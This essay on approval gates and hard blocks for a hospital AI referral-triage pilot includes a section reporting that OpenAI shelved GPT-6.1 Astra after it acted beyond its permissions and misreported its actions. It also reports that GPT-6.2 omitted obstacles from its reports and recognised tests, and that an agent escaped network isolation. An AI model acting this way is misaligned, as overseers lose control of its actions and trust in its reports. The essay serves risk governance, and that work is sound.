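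Edits in the lowest tier can be riskier than their length suggests. In the experiment with financial drafts, changing one number in the instructions switched the AI reviewer's checks on or off, and an edit that short would fall in the lowest tier. The hospital should therefore assign the tier after replaying the shadowed letters with the new wording. If no urgent patient's rating changes for the worse, automated approval is enough. Otherwise, a clinician has to review the edit.

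Tiers also give people a reason to split a large change into small ones. Ten edits that each alter 1% of ratings could together alter 10% without any of them reaching the domain lead. To prevent this, the replay should compare each new version with the last one that all the leads approved, not with the previous day's.

Sign-off can also be delayed because an approver is absent. AWS suggests that low-risk changes go through automatically after a set time, while riskier ones pass to a backup approver. A pilot should never start without explicit approval, so the hospital needs a trained deputy for each of the five leads and for the medical director.

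Unlike widening the pilot, stopping the system should not require signatures. A clerk who sees urgent patients going into routine slots should be able to halt it at once and explain afterwards. To restart it, the hospital would need new approval from the leads whose statements the incident has put in doubt.

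## Why a serious unmitigated risk should stop the start

Suppose the hospital connects its stop switch to the booking component, completes its hazard record, puts someone on call on Friday evenings and decides what to tell patients. Four of the five leads can now sign, but the domain lead cannot, because the system marks 40 of 100 urgent patients as routine and nobody has measured how many of these errors the reviewer catches. The project team wants to start anyway because every other check has passed, the pilot will save staff time, and the medical director is willing to accept the risk.

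A serious unmitigated risk is a hard block: the pilot cannot start, whatever the other results are and whoever is willing to sign. People usually weigh a decision's benefits against its harms, so a rule that rules this out needs a justification.

### The argument for a hard block

An overall score lets many small successes offset one grave harm. Suppose the pilot saves ten minutes on each of its 1,500 referrals, or 250 hours in all, but delays 18 urgent patients. Counting each delayed patient as ten lost hours gives a net gain of 70 hours, while counting each as 20 gives a net loss of 110. The result depends on a figure that few clinicians would want to defend to a patient. This objection depends on the harm being severe. If the worst outcome were a duplicate letter, it would be sensible to weigh it against the saved time.

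It is hard to choose a weight that would make a score protect delayed patients enough. No finite weight is obviously right, and an infinite one would forbid every referral process, including the present one, because all of them carry some risk of death. The hard block avoids this problem because it applies only to risks above the accepted level. The hospital still makes a trade-off when it sets that level, but it does so before seeing the results and before anyone has promised a launch date.

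A short shadow run also cannot show that a rare harm is rare enough. Suppose a fault in the booking component drops one patient in 10,000 from the waiting list. A run of 2,000 referrals would contain no such case 82% of the time, and a clean run of that length is compatible with up to 15 lost patients in every 10,000 referrals. How rare a harm needs to be depends on its severity, since one duplicate letter in 10,000 would hardly matter. Whether the pilot could safely supply the missing evidence depends on whether the harm can be reversed. If staff can put a lost patient back on the list the next day, they can learn about the fault from the first few cases with little harm to patients.

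Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) make the same point about the most advanced AI systems in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*. Older high-risk industries improved their safety practices by learning from accidents, but harms that are irreversible or global in scale leave little opportunity to learn that way. The hospital needs this reasoning for faults it has never observed, but not for the missed urgent patients, who are common in the log.

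The people exposed to the risk often did not choose it. A general practitioner sends the letter, the hospital decides how to process it, and the patient may never learn that software rated her urgency. She did not choose the risk of an overworked clinician either, so her lack of choice is a reason to avoid adding to the risk she already faces, not to require a pilot with no risk. Asking for her consent would help only if the hospital could tell her how large the risk was. The objection is stronger when the possible harm is severe, because organisations often impose small inconveniences on people without asking. It is also stronger when the harm is irreversible, because the hospital can compensate a patient for a wasted journey but cannot give back the months in which a tumour grew.

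Finally, a risk is usually easiest to mitigate before the start. Adding a field for the doctor's worries means changing one form and repeating the tests. After a 60-day pilot, staff would also have to reread 1,500 letters, which takes 100 hours at four minutes each, and contact every patient with a wrong rating. The added difficulty depends on how much staff would have to undo and whether they can, so irreversibility matters more here than severity. Some faults appear only when real people respond to the system, and no preparation would find them easily. This is therefore a reason to fix a known risk first, but not to wait until the hospital has found every possible one.

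Severity and irreversibility together suggest different rules for different harms:

| | Staff can undo the harm | Nobody can undo the harm |
|---|---|---|
| Minor | A duplicate letter: weigh it against the benefits | A morning lost to a needless appointment: weigh it against the benefits |
| Severe | A deleted waiting list: start once staff have shown that they can restore it in time | A late cancer diagnosis: do not start until a measure has been shown to prevent it |

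### Vetoes and composite scores

Srivastava's framework for AI pilots shows how an organisation could build such a rule into its procedure. It rates a proposal from 1 to 3 on its controls, where 3 is weakest, and from 1 to 3 on its consequences, where 3 is worst. The consequence rating is the highest of three separate ratings, for severity, spread and difficulty of recovery. A harm that affects only one person therefore still gets a 3 if it is severe enough. The two ratings give a risk tier:

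| Controls | Consequences 1 | Consequences 2 | Consequences 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Low | Low | Medium |
| 2 | Low | Medium | High |
| 3 | Medium | High | Critical |

A further rule can move the tier up or down one step, depending on how often the system fails. The policy allows a pilot if the risk is no higher than the "high" tier. The hospital's risk of missing urgent patients would rate 3 for consequences and, until someone tests the reviewer, probably 3 for controls. That makes the risk critical, and a 40% miss rate would hardly justify moving it down a step. If the hospital showed that its review deserved a 1 for controls, the risk would start at medium. The miss rate could then raise it to high at most, so the pilot could go ahead.

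Some conditions override the table. A hard blocker prohibits the proposed action at any scale. A veto puts the proposal into a restricted tier and sends it back for redesign, and the organisation can then assess a smaller version as a new proposal. In one test, Srivastava added a hard blocker to the assessment of a synthetic refund tool that had passed its risk and value checks. The decision changed from expansion to stop, although the tool still passed both checks. For the hospital, missed urgent referrals call for a veto rather than a hard blocker, because a redesigned pilot could be safe.

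Srivastava contrasts this with a public code sample from AWS that scores proposed AI projects. For one made-up project, the program calculated a composite score of 4.4, a readiness score of 5.0 and a risk rating of 25 out of 25. It returned "conditional go", because the code returns "no go" only when three conditions all hold, so even the highest possible risk rating does not stop a project by itself. According to the sample's documentation, any one of the three conditions is enough, which would have given this project a "no go".

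A rule that refuses a project when any of the three conditions holds is much stricter than one that requires all three. If each condition held for 10% of projects, independently of the others, the first rule would refuse 27% of projects and the second would refuse 0.1%.

But a rule that needs only one condition to stop a project still fails if its list omits the condition that matters. Another of Srivastava's made-up proposals would run a vendor's model on payment-card data without a lawful basis. Both versions of the AWS rule returned "conditional go", whereas Srivastava's framework put the proposal on hold. A "no go" also gives a project team little guidance on what to do next. For a tool that would issue refunds by itself, the stricter AWS rule returned "no go", while Srivastava's framework allowed a shadow run.

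None of this shows that Srivastava's thresholds are right, because he has not tested them in a real organisation. His software tests show only that the program follows its rules, not whether those rules prevent harm.

A review of an earlier version of the program found three ways past its risk check, each of which ended in permission to expand. In one, reviewers had caught none of 59 planted unsafe actions, but the program used the 85% catch rate assumed in the plan. The hospital should therefore test its own block by submitting a mock proposal with a known, serious and unmitigated risk and checking that the block stops it.

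### Delay, labels and discretion

#### When delay does more harm

Blocking the start also harms people if the delayed system would have helped them. Suppose the hospital receives 20,000 referrals a year, 1,000 of them urgent, and its present process makes 40 of the urgent patients wait too long. A finished system with good review would reduce this to ten, so each month of delay would mean that two or three more patients wait too long. The seeded test of the reviewer, with errors planted in 10% of 590 letters, would take 24 days at 25 letters a day, so about two more patients would wait too long because of it.

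Starting without the test would also delay patients. The present process would delay three of the pilot's 75 or so urgent patients. The pilot was estimated to delay 4.5 with a reviewer who catches 85% of the system's errors and 18 with one who catches 40%, which is 1.5 or 15 more than now. If *p* is the probability that the reviewer is the poor one, starting at once would delay an average of 1.5 × (1 − *p*) + 15 × *p* extra patients. This exceeds the two patients delayed by testing whenever *p* is above about 4%. The hospital would have to be about 96% sure that its reviewer is the better one to justify skipping the test, and the experiments on human review do not support that much confidence.

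Blocking the pilot would harm patients if the present process were bad enough. If that process made 30% of urgent patients wait too long, it would delay 22 or 23 of the 75, and the pilot would delay fewer even with the poor reviewer. The hospital should therefore set the accepted level of risk by comparison with what happens to patients now. If it assessed only the new system, it would always favour keeping the present process.

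#### Inflated and softened severity labels

If a "major" rating can stop a pilot, people who want the pilot have a reason to write "considerable" instead. Someone who dislikes the project can exaggerate a hazard, because nearly any fault could lead to a death through a long enough chain of events. Inflated ratings soon make a block unworkable. If a hazard record has 20 minor entries and each has a 5% chance of being wrongly rated "major", the chance of at least one false block is 64%.

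Vague language makes both kinds of distortion easier. Stelling and colleagues reviewed the safety policies of 12 AI developers and found that the developers often set thresholds using words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without measurable conditions. Every developer scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would tolerate.

The hospital can tie the label to a specific outcome. On the NHS grid, "major" covers the death of one patient. Whoever assigns the label should have to describe a credible path from the fault to that outcome, starting from a real or simulated letter. This is easy for the hoarse patient's referral, but would be much harder for a misspelt street name on a letter that the patient also receives by text message. Two people, at least one of them with no stake in the launch date, could rate each hazard separately and settle any difference before the gate.

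#### The official who accepts the risk

An accountable official may decide that a benefit is worth a serious risk, and hospitals depend on people who can do this. Suppose illness leaves nobody to read referral letters for two weeks. Every urgent patient would have to wait, but the system would get 60 in 100 of them an early appointment. A medical director would be right to switch it on for those two weeks, and it would be bad to have a rule that prevented her.

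That case differs from the proposed pilot because its alternative is worse for the same patients. In an ordinary week, staff already rate the letters, so the director would be accepting a larger risk on behalf of people who gain little from it. She also would not know the size of that risk, since the estimate ranges from four to 18 delayed patients. She has the authority to accept a residual risk on the assumption that someone has reduced and measured it.

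The hospital could allow an exception when the people exposed would be worse off without the system. The director would have to write down the comparison and set an end date for the exception, and someone outside the project would have to agree. The hospital should also publish how often it makes exceptions, because staff will learn to treat the block as advice if the hospital overrides it for every second pilot.

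### When a narrower scope is a mitigation

A better reply is for the project team to accept that the risk is serious, shrink the pilot until the risk is tolerable, and then start. This is often the right answer, and the gate exists partly to encourage it. In Srivastava's example of a tool that issues refunds after approval, the proposed scope was 1,644 refunds a day of up to $200 each. The risk tier stayed critical even with full credit for every required control, so no pilot result could have justified that scope. Srivastava recommended redesigning the scope before paying for a pilot.

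But a smaller pilot does not always reduce the risk to each person in it. If the hospital cuts its volume from 25 referrals a day to five, the expected number of delayed patients with the poor reviewer falls from 18 to between three and four, but each urgent patient is still just as likely to be rated wrongly and to have the reviewer miss the error. For refunds, a lower volume or a lower limit is a real mitigation, because the organisation bears the loss and can afford a small one.

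Narrowing the pilot works only if it removes the dangerous cases and something other than the faulty component identifies them. Suppose the hospital excludes suspected cancer referrals but relies on the urgency component to identify them. The component would miss the hoarse patient again, and she would stay in the pilot. A text search for the word "cancer" would find her letter, but it would miss one that describes a lump without naming cancer. If the search removed 90% of urgent patients, seven or eight would remain among the pilot's 1,500 referrals. At the present miss rate, the system would mark three of them routine. The number could be higher, since letters the search misses are probably harder to rate.

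The limit also has to hold when something goes wrong. If a setting in the booking component restricts the pilot to one clinic, a software update could reset it, so the hospital should test the limit in the same way as its other safeguards. The hospital also needs enough staff time to handle the excluded cases. If it has already cut staff hours in expectation of savings, urgent patients may wait longer than they did before the pilot.

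### OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI stopped a release for similar reasons in late September 2026, when it abandoned its plan to release an AI model called GPT-6.1 Astra in October. The model was meant to carry out long tasks with little human help. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) reports that in internal tests the model performed tasks it did not have permission for, without checking back. In some tests it also gave an inaccurate account of its actions.

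According to Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch after safety tests*, the model had improved at complex tasks and was less likely to stop before finishing one. A composite score could therefore easily have favoured release. These improvements may also have contributed to the problem, because a model that persists through obstacles is more likely to persist past a limit.

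It is less clear that OpenAI applied a hard block. Saachi Jain, its head of safety systems, spoke of a trade-off and said the model "didn't quite meet the bar". Her words could describe a fixed minimum or a judgement that weighed several factors. OpenAI also had other reasons for caution at the time, including public scrutiny after several security incidents.

The delay was short. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) reports that OpenAI released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, nearly two months later. OpenAI's safety report for the new model, *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), is dated 17 November. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, thezvi's commentary on that report, quotes its main results. The new model performed about as well as GPT-6 Astra, the version already on sale, on most tests of whether it follows its users' intentions, but it was more likely to leave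 out known obstacles when it reported on its work.

Inaccurate reporting was one of the reasons OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1, but the quoted result compares GPT-6.2 with GPT-6, not with GPT-6.1. It therefore cannot show whether GPT-6.2 met the standard that GPT-6.1 missed or whether OpenAI lowered the standard. GPT-6.2 also showed more signs of recognising when it was being tested, which makes good test results weaker evidence of how it behaves in use. Outside readers could judge the decision much better if OpenAI had published the standard before either set of results.

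#### Limits that held and limits that did not

OpenAI has also limited scope to reduce risk. In August, it paused parts of its work on GPT-6 Astra. Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) calls the pause possibly the first public case of a leading developer slowing a model because of cybersecurity concerns. Before the release, OpenAI announced that only a group of testers would at first have access to the model's most advanced cybersecurity abilities.

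Such a limit can be short-lived. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Unlocks Cyber Power as Google Slashes AI Costs* reports that GPT-6.2 went on open sale with cyber abilities comparable to those OpenAI had restricted to vetted teams two weeks earlier. The passages thezvi quotes make the change look smaller, because OpenAI planned to keep the versions that refuse fewer cyber requests for a separately approved group. For everyone else, the limit depends on the model's refusals. OpenAI's tests had found both GPT-6.2 models less resistant than before to attempts to bypass those refusals, and the company adjusted them before release. A limit that depends on refusals needs the same testing as a stop switch.

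Isolation can fail in a similar way. On 20 September, an OpenAI agent meant to train offline got through a gap in the network restrictions and reached a public chatbot. Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* reports that monitoring raised an alert after 15 minutes and that the training run stopped about two and a half hours later. The agent was not GPT-6.1 Astra. OpenAI paused similar work on its most capable models and, according to Bloomberg, resumed training only after cutting off their internet access. Anthropic has also reported incidents in which test versions of its models reached other organisations' systems online.

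In these incidents, the developers had relied on a barrier that was incomplete. The hospital would be doing the same if its "test" booking component turned out to be connected to the live calendar. At one booking every 20 seconds, the component would make 450 bookings during a delay of two and a half hours between the alert and the stop.

#### What chosen cases cannot prove

Cases like these show that a hazard is possible and how it can arise, but not how often a risky start ends badly. Suppose 1,000 organisations start pilots with a serious unmitigated risk and 20 of the pilots cause public harm. Journalists and investigators write about those 20, while the other 980 organisations have no reason to disclose the risk they took. A reader who collects the published cases finds only failures, although the true failure rate is 2%. She would find the same 20 cases if only 40 organisations had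 taken the risk and half of them had failed.

Nobody can observe what GPT-6.1 Astra would have done if it had been released, so shelving it doesn't prove that the block prevented harm. To estimate how much blocks help, researchers would need a register in which organisations record each pilot's known risks before it starts and its outcome afterwards, even when nothing goes wrong. Without such a register, the case for a block rests mostly on reasoning about how severe and irreversible the harm could be.

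### Written commitments to stop

An organisation that intends to stop a risky start can say so in advance, for example at the go/no-go decision in the US National Institute of Standards and Technology's framework. This commitment is harder for AI developers to make in their own policies, because it could delay their own products.

In a review for SaferAI, which assesses AI developers' risk management, Stelling and colleagues scored 12 of these policies against 65 criteria that they adapted from risk management in fields such as aviation and nuclear power. The scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%. Most companies used phrases such as "may consider" or "as appropriate" about pausing development, and it was unclear who had the final decision or a veto. Some companies had weakened earlier commitments without explaining why.

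Several policies also measure risk relative to competitors. This is understandable, because a company that stops alone may prevent little harm if others release similar systems. But if every company may accept whatever risk its rivals accept, the standard can gradually fall without anyone deciding to lower it. The reasoning doesn't apply to the hospital, because its patients are no safer when a neighbouring hospital takes the same risk.

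The scores measure written policies, and a company may act more or less cautiously than its policy requires. They also involve subjective judgement, and the benchmark comes from an earlier paper led by Siméon Campos, one of the reviewers. Still, existing practices could raise the low scores considerably. A company that combined the best practices found among the 12 would score 54%, three times the median. For governance, which includes who decides and who checks, it would score 75%.

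The law may discourage clearer promises. California's SB-53 requires large developers to publish such policies, and a company can face a fine of up to $1 million for violating its own. What counts as a violation remains unclear. A promise to pause "as appropriate" is hard to break, so a company that writes a precise threshold may take on more legal risk than one that stays vague. Regulators could fix this by requiring a minimum level of detail.

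The benchmark in the review links two measurements. One indicates how large a risk is, the other how well the controls work. If the first reaches a threshold, the second must reach a matching one, and if it can't, the company pauses. The hospital can write its rule in the same form. If the system misses a share *m* of urgent patients and the hospital accepts a share *r* after review, the reviewer must catch at least

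*c* = 1 − *r* / *m*

With an accepted share of 2%, a miss rate of 40% requires a catch rate of 95%, and a miss rate of 10% requires 80%. If the vendor reduces the miss rate to 2%, the formula no longer requires any review for this purpose. A project team that falls short of the required catch rate can improve the system, the review or both.

To make this a real commitment, the hospital should name one person who can stop the pilot from starting and a different person who can lift that block. Stelling and colleagues point out that without a log of changes, outsiders cannot tell a sensible revision from a weakened promise. If the hospital later raises the accepted share from 2% to 5%, it should record the date, the reason and whether anyone had already seen the results.

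### The decision on the referral system

The pilot should not start in its proposed form. A missed urgent referral can lead to a late cancer diagnosis and death, and no measure has been shown to reduce that risk to the accepted level. The hospital can resolve this in either of two ways.

The first is for a clinician to read every letter that the system marks routine before the booking takes effect. The clinician should rate the urgency from the original letter, and the more urgent of the two ratings should stand. An urgent patient then gets a routine appointment only if both the system and the clinician miss the urgency. The result should therefore be no worse than the present process, provided the clinician has as much time per letter as now and is not influenced by the system.

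The hospital could easily break that last condition by sending the clinician only letters marked routine, because she would then know the system's answer before reading them. It should give her all 25 letters each day, with the one or so that the system marks urgent mixed in. She can read them all in the two hours she has. If she is away, the letters wait or go to another clinician, and the booking component does nothing until someone has read them.

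This arrangement gives up most of the time the urgency component was supposed to save. The hospital would still learn whether the reading and booking components work on real referrals, and it would collect a clinician's independent rating of every letter. It could use those ratings to check whether the urgency component is improving before relying on it.

The other way is to limit the pilot to referrals that contain almost no urgent cases, such as yearly reviews of patients with a stable condition. The practice would have to mark these on the referral form, so that the selection doesn't depend on the system. The hospital would also have to check that urgent cases are rare in this category. If it examines 299 such past referrals and finds none urgent, up to 1% could still be urgent. In a pilot of 1,500, that would mean up to 15 urgent patients, six of whom the system would mark routine at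 its present miss rate. Checking 2,995 past referrals and finding none urgent would lower that upper limit from six missed patients to fewer than one. Staff could do most of this check from existing records, which include the final urgency and any later emergency admission.

The block would stay in place if the only change were a lower daily volume, a higher agreement rate, the vendor's promise of a better model next month or the medical director's signature. If the vendor delivers a better model, the hospital can run it in shadow mode on new urgent referrals while the restricted pilot continues.
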